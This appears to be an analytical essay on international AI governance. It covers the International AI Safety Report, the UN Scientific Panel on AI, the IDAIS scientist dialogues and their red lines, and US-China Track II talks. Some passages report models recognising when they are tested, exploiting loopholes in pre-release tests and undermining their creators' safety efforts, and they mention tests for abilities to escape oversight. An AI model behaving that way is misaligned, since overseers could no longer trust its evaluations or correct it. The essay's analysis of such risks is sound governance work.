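Suppose that American and Chinese laboratories built a joint test of whether their unreleased models could break into the software that runs power grids. Bucknall and colleagues set no threshold that a project must meet, but this one would rate poorly on their criteria. The testers would have to share their best methods for getting a model to attack, which would help whichever side was behind. A realistic test would also need details of real grids. If each side ran the other's model, it could try to steal or tamper with it. Each government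 would also learn from the scores how strong the other's models were.

This is also some of the most urgent work. The 2026 Consensus calls for harder tests of cyber capabilities, and its contributors thought that better tests of dangerous capabilities might be critical within months. The studies give different advice about such tests. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations riskier than protocols, especially evaluations that touch on weapons or cyberattacks. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss evaluations of these same capabilities. Guest and Williams would let even unofficial experts share technical details of one kind of test, which checks for abilities that could help an AI system escape human oversight. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both 2025 papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.

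Countries can discuss tests without running them together, which resolves part of the disagreement. Officials could agree on which abilities to test for and what result should trigger action, and each country could then test its own models at home. They would not have to exchange attack methods or models, and officials are better placed than academics to decide what their country can safely reveal. The US and China began an official dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #82*, and they could try this approach there. However, neither side could check the other's results. A government that suspected its rival of hiding a dangerous model would have little reason to believe a reassuring score, so verification matters even though it carries some risk of its own.

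## The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel

Yoshua Bengio leads both main international assessments of AI science. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and focuses on the risks of the most advanced systems. He also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report came out in July 2026 and covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. Both groups summarise what research shows and where researchers disagree. They run no tests of their own, unlike the institutes in the International Network, and they don't recommend policies.

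### The Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. The second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

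Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, each nominated an expert to an advisory panel for the second edition, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. The nominees comment on a draft, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The writing team of more than 30 people decides which comments to accept, so a government can ask its nominee to object to a passage but can't have it removed. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

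Britain has more influence than the other governments, mostly over how the project is run. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the copyright. None of this gives British officials control of the findings, but the project would struggle if they withdrew their staff.

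The United States is not among the 29 countries. The report probably lost little expertise as a result, because its writers include researchers at Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts. The absence matters more for whether officials in Washington will consider the report. Even the countries that nominated experts have not endorsed the contents, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. British and Indian ministers came closest to an endorsement by writing forewords.

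Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the subject in 2026 to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered, partly so that their work would complement the UN Panel's. They sort the remaining risks into three categories:

- malicious use, such as cyberattacks, fraud and help with biological or chemical weapons
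- malfunctions, including unreliable answers and loss of human control over a system
- systemic risks, meaning effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves

One of the more worrying findings in the International AI Safety Report is that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, as some agents did in the International Network's exercise, and to exploit loopholes in the tests that developers run before release. The report also found that 12 companies had published or updated plans in 2025 for managing such risks, but that most of these efforts remained voluntary.

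An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. When the first edition came out, AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes. By the second edition, they could reliably finish some that take about half an hour. Bengio's team therefore publishes shorter "key updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk.

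### How the UN chose 40 experts

UN member states promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on technology that they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly set up the Panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which passed without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must produce a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add briefs on particular themes. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Panel may not deal with military AI.

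More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel during an open call in September and October 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the Assembly. He had to weigh expertise against a balance of regions and sexes, and could choose no more than two people with the same nationality or employer. He chose 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

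A government therefore has less say over who sits on the UN Panel than over its nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel. But that nominee only comments on a text that others write, while the UN Panel's members write their Panel's reports themselves.

The Panel's appointment in February 2026 was more contentious than the resolution had been. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and its representative called the Panel and the related Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against it. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe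 and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not vote against him separately.

### The preliminary report

In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel had until July to produce something for governments to discuss. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before releasing the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

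The preliminary report covers a much wider range of topics than the Safety Report, from agriculture and economic growth to human rights and child safety. It includes, for example, a study of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The software turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a statement that the patient had received intravenous insecticides.

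Much of the report is about who controls AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, standards and company codes, and found little measurement of whether they work.

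The Panel lists several questions it can't yet answer with confidence. It doesn't know whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies grow faster. It also considers the risk of terrorists or criminals using AI to cause a pandemic to be poorly understood, even though studies show that AI is lowering the expertise they would need. Research funders may find this list more useful than the findings, because it shows where another study would add the most.

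Both of Bengio's groups describe an "evidence dilemma". If officials regulate AI before they have enough evidence, they may adopt measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. According to Tanner and colleagues, officials and experts at a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI saw views of AI risk converging across international venues, partly because the two reports cover many of the same issues.

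The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report for the evidence dilemma and also cites the October 2025 update. Besides Bengio, two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Still, the UN report shows that a much more varied group, with members from Iran and Russia, was willing to endorse similar conclusions.

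### Facts without recommendations

At the launch, journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. The question was topical because the US government had just lifted an order that had forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. One reporter asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before release. According to a United Nations transcript of the briefing, Bengio replied that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences. Ressa said that leaving policy out made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

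A reporter from the news agency AFP pointed out that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had also described the science for decades and that "it didn't work". Bengio answered that the UN had created the Global Dialogue to discuss policy, and that scientists on the Panel were free to campaign in their own names.

The Panel did not keep entirely to its own rule. Its report calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and describes what a balanced approach to governing AI would include. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, says the report also proposes a global AI fund. At the briefing, Ressa said the report was "very firm" that governments should regulate the machinery of manipulation and not individual pieces of content, which most people would consider a recommendation.

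McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, argues that no panel on this subject could be non-political. Experts have to decide what counts as an opportunity and which risks deserve attention, and these choices reflect assumptions about the role AI should play in society. He notes, for instance, that the Panel warns about the power of a few companies while treating the rapid spread of their technology as desirable. His argument is persuasive, but it applies to every assessment of this kind, including the Safety Report. Bengio's rule still has some value, because a government can accept that models sometimes deceive their testers without accepting a particular law about it.

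### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN meeting where the Panel presents its work to governments. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first one, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every member state could attend, and 163 of the 193 sent delegations. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

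The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the Panel had an hour on the first morning, followed by speeches by ministers and then a session for companies, academics and civil society. Other sessions covered the opportunities and implications of AI, the divides between countries, safety and security, and human rights.

The organisers had spent six months consulting beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to develop and govern AI.

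The difference is understandable. Most UN members are developing countries with no company that could build a leading model, so they may worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it. In February, China had already urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

The governments' priority is also more prominent in the outcome. In a non-binding summary, the co-chairs named four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as AI's promise for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. Safety was one of the meeting's four themes but is not one of these areas, although the co-chairs mentioned weighing opportunities against risks. Either the delegates cared less about safety or they found less to agree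 on about it.

The United States attended despite having voted against the Panel, but kept its involvement at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. The European Union's representative argued for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. At the Forum for Cooperation on AI later that month, participants agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any international forum.

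The Panel's members serve until February 2029, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that session must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Their text will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly may decide whether to continue either body. If it keeps the Panel but lets the Dialogue lapse, the experts will spend more than half their term writing reports without a dedicated meeting of governments to receive them. They could still brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

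### Comparison with the climate panel

People have wanted an IPCC for AI since at least 2018, when Canada and France proposed the body that became the Global Partnership on AI. In the IPCC, governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN Panel's founders chose a different arrangement. He represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

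| | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in appointments | 29 countries nominate advisers | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members from the Secretary-General's list | Governments appoint the leadership |
| Control of the text | The writers and the chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Scientists write the reports; governments approve the policymakers' summary line by line |
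| Frequency | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year, with briefs on particular themes | Every six to seven years |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |

Line-by-line approval gives governments a stake in the result. A minister whose officials have accepted a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few activists. No government has approved the text of the Safety Report or the UN Panel's report in this way, so governments can ignore whatever they find inconvenient.

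Government approval leads to delay and bargaining. Oweke says that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and Bengio had the same problem in mind when he defended the UN Panel's rule against recommendations. The delay is an even stronger argument against requiring approval. If scientists had begun a six-year review when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would not finish until late 2028.

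The new bodies' speed also causes problems. The IPCC's long cycles give reviewers time to examine several drafts. Oweke points out that the UN Panel's briefs will receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Even a quickly written report can lag behind AI. Top scores on one test, which experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Ressa admitted at the launch that the report's figures ran only to May, which already felt "like a while ago".

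During the negotiations, developing countries asked for a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and for a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested a middle way, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. The council might have given more governments a reason to defend the findings, but it would also have given them a forum for disputing them.

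### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which argued that the Panel had not shown it was independent of either industry or governments. They stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence, but wanted the Panel to publish enough for outsiders to judge whether it was independent. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

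Their first complaint is that the Panel discloses too little about its funding. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology industry, but does not reveal how much each gave, how much was in kind or whether there were conditions. Under the General Assembly's resolution, donors' contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names barely meets that requirement.

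The researchers also object that the Panel has not published its members' financial and professional interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee to review them. The issue has practical importance for the UN Panel because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Readers of the chapter on market concentration, for example, might reasonably want to know which of its authors own shares in the companies it describes.

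Tucker and colleagues' third criticism is that the report's treatment of disagreement conceals the most useful information. The Panel's task includes recording where scientists differ, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa's account of the drafting supports this criticism. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and explained that 40 people who have to agree will move towards the centre. Readers therefore learn what nearly everyone on the Panel accepts, but not how many members would have gone further.

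The report describes some disputes among outside experts, such as whether AI-enabled interference affected particular elections and how AI affects economic growth, but it does not describe the range of opinion within the Panel. In February, diplomats and experts at a meeting in New York had recommended making disagreements explicit and explaining the assumptions behind them, according to the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

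The UN had answered part of the criticism before it appeared. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The preliminary report adds that members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and that the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on matters of content. Tucker and colleagues were therefore wrong to write that the Panel's documents do not address its independence from states. But these are only assurances, and they do not answer the questions about donations, personal interests and internal disagreement.

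The Umeå researchers' complaint about the report's priorities is less convincing. They say the report emphasises catastrophic risk and covers the harms of existing systems much less thoroughly, and that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. Bengio did emphasise catastrophic harm when he presented the report. But the text has separate chapters on human rights and on culture and child safety, and its executive summary begins its discussion of risk with sexual deepfakes and chatbot users' mental health. The researchers are more convincing when they say the Panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

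They also want a clearer separation between the Panel and its secretariat, which the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. That office has its own policies to promote. Oweke recalls that governments did not want it to run the secretariat and had hoped to draw on expertise from across the UN. That partly happened, as the staff who supported the report came from several agencies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union.

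Many of these problems arose because governments could not agree on detailed rules for the Panel. They passed a vague resolution that doesn't say how the Panel should settle disputes or approve its reports, so the members had to work out their own procedures while writing a report in three months. In February, Britain's representative had asked them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. Doing this before the 2027 report would take the members almost no effort and would meet several of the Umeå researchers' demands.

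### From risk category to law

The Safety Report appears to have influenced legislation. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the July forum, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 draw on the Safety Report and on a report about frontier AI written for the state. The rules could only have drawn on the first edition of the Safety Report, because the law took effect a month before the second came out.

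Loss of control is the easiest category to trace. The Safety Report treats it as a type of malfunction, and SB 53's reporting rules also cover it. But the governments at Bletchley mentioned "issues of control" in their 2023 declaration, before the report existed. California's legislators could have taken the idea from that declaration, or directly from the many researchers who had been warning about it for years. The forum met under the Chatham House Rule, so readers can't ask the speaker what the claim is based on.

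Participants at the same forum said that the Safety Report's three categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, though the summary doesn't name the law. Three shared categories would be stronger evidence of influence than a single shared term, since two sets of drafters are less likely to arrive at them independently. Chinese drafters could also have learned of the categories from people involved in the report. China nominated an expert to the advisory panel, two senior advisers work at Tsinghua University, and one of the writers works at Concordia AI, which helped to run the 2026 Singapore Consensus.

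The UN Panel's report had been public for only three weeks when the forum met. The first real test of its influence will be the text that governments negotiate around the New York session in May 2027. If they adopt the Panel's point that countries need independent ways to measure what AI systems can do, as well as access to them, the Panel will have persuaded them to go beyond the priority they brought to Geneva.

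## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China and the West discuss the most serious risks of AI and sign a joint public statement. There have been five so far, the latest in London in 2026. No government appoints the scientists, and they recommend policies to governments, which members of the UN Panel are not supposed to do.

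### Organisers and participants

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both professors at Tsinghua University. Yao was China's first winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu.

The Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, runs the series. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation that helped organise the first meeting, and is now independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Its funders include two American foundations. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists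 $450,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and 2026.

People from AI companies also take part, however. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, both Chinese companies, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. IDAIS lists 19 signatories for 2023, four of them at Chinese institutions, and 32 for the 2025 Shanghai meeting, nearly half of them at Chinese institutions.

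The scientists usually talk among themselves and draft a statement, then present it to officials or executives. In Beijing they met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. In Venice their audience included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The series is therefore mainly a Track II dialogue with officials as its audience, although a few serving officials have also signed statements, such as Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

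Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that helped run the 2026 Singapore Consensus, has counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and Western countries. IDAIS is unusual among such dialogues in focusing on the safety of the most advanced systems. An earlier count found eight dialogues since 2022, and only two were about that subject. The count of 12 predates the 2026 survey announced in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, and the number has probably changed since.

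### Five meetings, five statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The organisers' website gives this location, as does *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the event's partners. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* instead places the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit shortly afterwards. The website dates the meeting to 31 October, but the scientists met earlier that month and released their statement on the 31st.

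In that statement, the scientists warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to make registration compulsory for models above a certain level of capability, including copies of open models, and to require independent audits. They said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for "clear red lines", but did not say where any of them were. If a system crossed one, its operator would have to shut down every copy immediately.

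They drew five of them in Beijing in March 2024. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- give anyone substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
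- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The rule on power restricts only what a system does, but the rule on cyberattacks forbids even the ability to carry them out. Developers may already have broken the rule on cyberattacks, because OpenAI's GPT-6 models have since broken into a simulated company network in a British test. The rule on self-improvement is weaker than it sounds, because it still allows AI to improve AI as long as a human approves and takes part.

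To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations. They also put the burden of proof on developers. Six months later, in Venice, they worked out what such a proof might involve.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model is close to a red line. For the red line on weapons of mass destruction, for example, a threshold might be a certain score on a test of solving laboratory problems. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further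 training or release.

Engineers in other safety-critical industries routinely write safety cases. But the signatories admitted that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist, so a government that applied the rule strictly would ban the most capable models until it was developed.

The Venice statement also addressed how states could check whether their rivals were keeping promises to enforce the red lines, without learning developers' secrets. The scientists asked for international funds to develop such methods, including audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. They also wanted national authorities to agree on how to report incidents and respond to severe ones. Their funding request became less precise, changing from a third of research budgets to funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

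At the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists again called for safety assurance from developers and for red lines, which now had to be verifiable, with an international body to coordinate standards. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that much of the text echoed earlier statements but in a more urgent tone. Signatories had previously described loss of control mostly as a future danger, but in Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

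In London in 2026, the scientists turned to misuse. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), they warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological risks would follow soon after. They asked states to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve their ability to test them. They also said the cyber threat should serve as a warning of larger problems, including loss of control.

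### Did governments take up the proposals?

Zhang, one of the conveners, makes the strongest claim of influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), he describes the statements as "a critical and credible source of references for many governments", including China's, when they make policy. He gave no examples, though he may know of some that outsiders don't. The organisers also report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing, but this may well have been politeness.

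Later Chinese texts are weaker evidence of IDAIS's influence than they first appear. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued four months after the Beijing meeting, called for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. But the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative) had already included the same four qualities in October 2023, before the scientists released their first statement.

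The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, is closer to what the scientists had asked for in Venice. It includes emergency response, sharing information about threats, and mutual recognition of safety tests between countries. But in its summary of the plan's safety provisions, Concordia AI mentions no red lines, model registration or safety cases, and says it was unclear who would carry out the plan.

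The best match is a risk management framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the same month. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines at a conference two months before Venice, so the Venice group could have got the idea of a warning level from Shanghai. Western companies already had similar frameworks. A laboratory and a think tank wrote the document as guidance for developers, so no company has to follow it.

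Two employees of CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. The day after the Shanghai meeting ended, CAICT led the release of revised safety commitments for Chinese companies, as the Chinese site Secrss reported. The companies promised to prevent risks "in frontier fields", but the text doesn't define those risks. CAICT had probably finished the text before its employees signed the statement, and their signatures didn't commit CAICT to anything.

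Many signatories do have access to policymakers:

- Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.
- Karine Perset, who signed the first statement, worked on the OECD's definitions of AI incidents.
- Lam Kwok-Yan runs Singapore's AI safety institute, and at least four of the eight academics who drafted the 2025 Singapore Consensus had signed an IDAIS statement.
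- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge who signed in Venice, went on to co-lead the report on frontier AI that reportedly helped to shape the state's law SB 53.

Cuéllar's case is the most direct link between a signatory and a law. But the OECD had been working on incident reporting since January 2023, and California could have adopted its rules without the Venice meeting. Governments generally chose these people for their existing expertise, so their appointments show how the proposals could have reached officials, but not that officials acted on them.

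The dialogues' influence on China's own AI safety body is harder to judge. In Venice the scientists urged states to give their AI safety institutes enough resources. Five months later a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls this a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI. Yao and Xue Lan, another regular signatory, spoke at the association's first major event. Meeting foreign colleagues plausibly helped persuade Chinese experts that they needed such a body. But Britain, the United States and others already had institutes, and China had an obvious diplomatic reason to want a counterpart.

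Evidence from 2026 suggests that the statements on loss of control have had little effect on Chinese regulators. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that the regulators still concentrate on whether AI-generated content obeys state rules. It predicts that proposals about loss of control will make little progress and that cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects. The scientists had chosen much the same subjects in London. In July, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) warned of threats from frontier AI to critical infrastructure, which was one of the London priorities, but its drafters could have reached that conclusion by following the hacking abilities of new models.

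None of these examples shows a government changing its position because of an IDAIS statement. The series more plausibly spread a vocabulary. A World Economic Forum (2025) article on "behavioural red lines", for instance, refers to the Beijing statement, and researchers in both countries now use the term for similar dangers.

### Objections to scientist-led statements

The participants are far from representative of AI researchers. At least nine of them, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell, helped write a 2024 paper that the University of Oxford announced under the headline *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but dismisses fears of extinction, is not on any list of signatories up to 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, according to Silicon UK, but this is less surprising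 because the participants were already worried about AI.

Defenders can reply that the meetings, which were never a survey, show that eminent Chinese and Western scientists who share the same fears can agree on remedies. That was far from certain in 2023. The UN consultations that Tanner and colleagues described also give some sign of wider concern, since most groups other than governments put safety first. However, those respondents also chose to take part, and by "safety" they may have meant something much broader than preventing a catastrophe.

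A second doubt is whether the Chinese participants are free to disagree with their government. Fu Ying, who has signed three of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister, and others work for state institutions. They have nevertheless signed demands that go well beyond Chinese policy, such as an international audit of national regulations. Attendance also doesn't seem to oblige anyone to sign. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not among the listed signatories. It is harder to know what the participants could not have said. The first three statements don't mention state surveillance or autonomous weapons, and a Chinese scientist might find it risky to criticise Beijing on either subject. Americans who work for AI companies or depend on government grants also have reasons for caution, though the penalties are usually milder.

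The agenda also deliberately leaves out most of the harm that AI does now, because the Safe AI Forum exists to reduce extreme risks. Another group of experts, who met in Athens in 2025, considered a wider range of risks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists seven areas for red lines, including children's safety, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, none of which is on the Beijing list.

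The usual defence of a narrow agenda, that rivals share an interest in avoiding catastrophe even when they disagree about rights, is sensible in principle. But Saad Siddiqui and colleagues found less overlap between American and Chinese documents on dangerous capabilities than on ordinary matters such as reliability. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, so the finding doesn't come from a hostile source. Extreme risks may be the most important subject for the two countries to discuss, but not the easiest. With a dozen dialogues under way, one can reasonably specialise, provided officials don't mistake its list of concerns for everything that worries scientists.

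Publishing a statement may make the discussion less frank. People who must sign a text within a few days have a reason to avoid awkward subjects and accept vague wording. The Beijing lines on power and weapons depend on the words "unduly" and "substantially", which nearly everyone can accept because nobody has defined them. Futurism found the Venice statement vague about what the risks were. The US-China group that met in Thailand published less, but it could spend its time debating one hypothetical accident in detail.

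Some of this loss is tolerable. The scientists still talk privately before they draft, and a public text shows outsiders who agreed to what. Guest and Williams advise participants in unofficial talks to withhold the frankest technical material anyway, such as what they have seen in an unreleased model.

Dong Ting (2025), a scholar at Tsinghua, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that the apparent consensus at conference after conference "masks a profound paradox". In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together which capabilities to test, what evidence developers should supply before release, and how outsiders can check it without seeing a model's weights. The Venice signatories asked for much the same research in 2024, but it would need laboratories and funding all year round, which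 a meeting of a few days can't provide.

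## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the US-China government talks

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It is one of about a dozen unofficial dialogues that Concordia AI has counted between China and the West. Only two countries take part, but one is China, which is not in the International Network, and the dialogue covers military AI, which is outside the UN Panel's remit. It has also run long enough to compare with the official US-China talks on AI, which began in 2024, lapsed after one meeting and resumed in September 2026.

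### How the group works

Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, credit the founding of the dialogue to Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who has signed several IDAIS statements, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. Brookings approached Fu after a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. Its funding has come from the Berggruen Institute, another American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded.

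Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, recalled the original worry at a public Brookings event in January 2025, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. An AI system had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. If each country built up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, they could end up in a war that neither wanted. Meserole also believed that norms on nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and spread from there, so it made sense to start with the two leading AI powers.

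By the time of that event, the group had held 11 rounds, about two a year, in third countries or online during the pandemic. It planned another for Munich the following month and was still active in mid-2026. The teams have stayed fairly stable. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Joe Biden, was leading the American side by 2025. Tsinghua draws on more than 20 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds.

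For the first few years the group published nothing. Meserole thought this helped people to speak freely, as did the dinners and side conversations. Before the early rounds each team sent the other written memos, and he found the ones on how AI systems fail the most valuable. If American planners believe the Chinese don't realise how often these systems go wrong, they will expect China to deploy its weapons early, and may skip some of their own safety work to keep up. The memos weakened this case for rushing, though only among people who read them, by showing each team that the other understood the failures.

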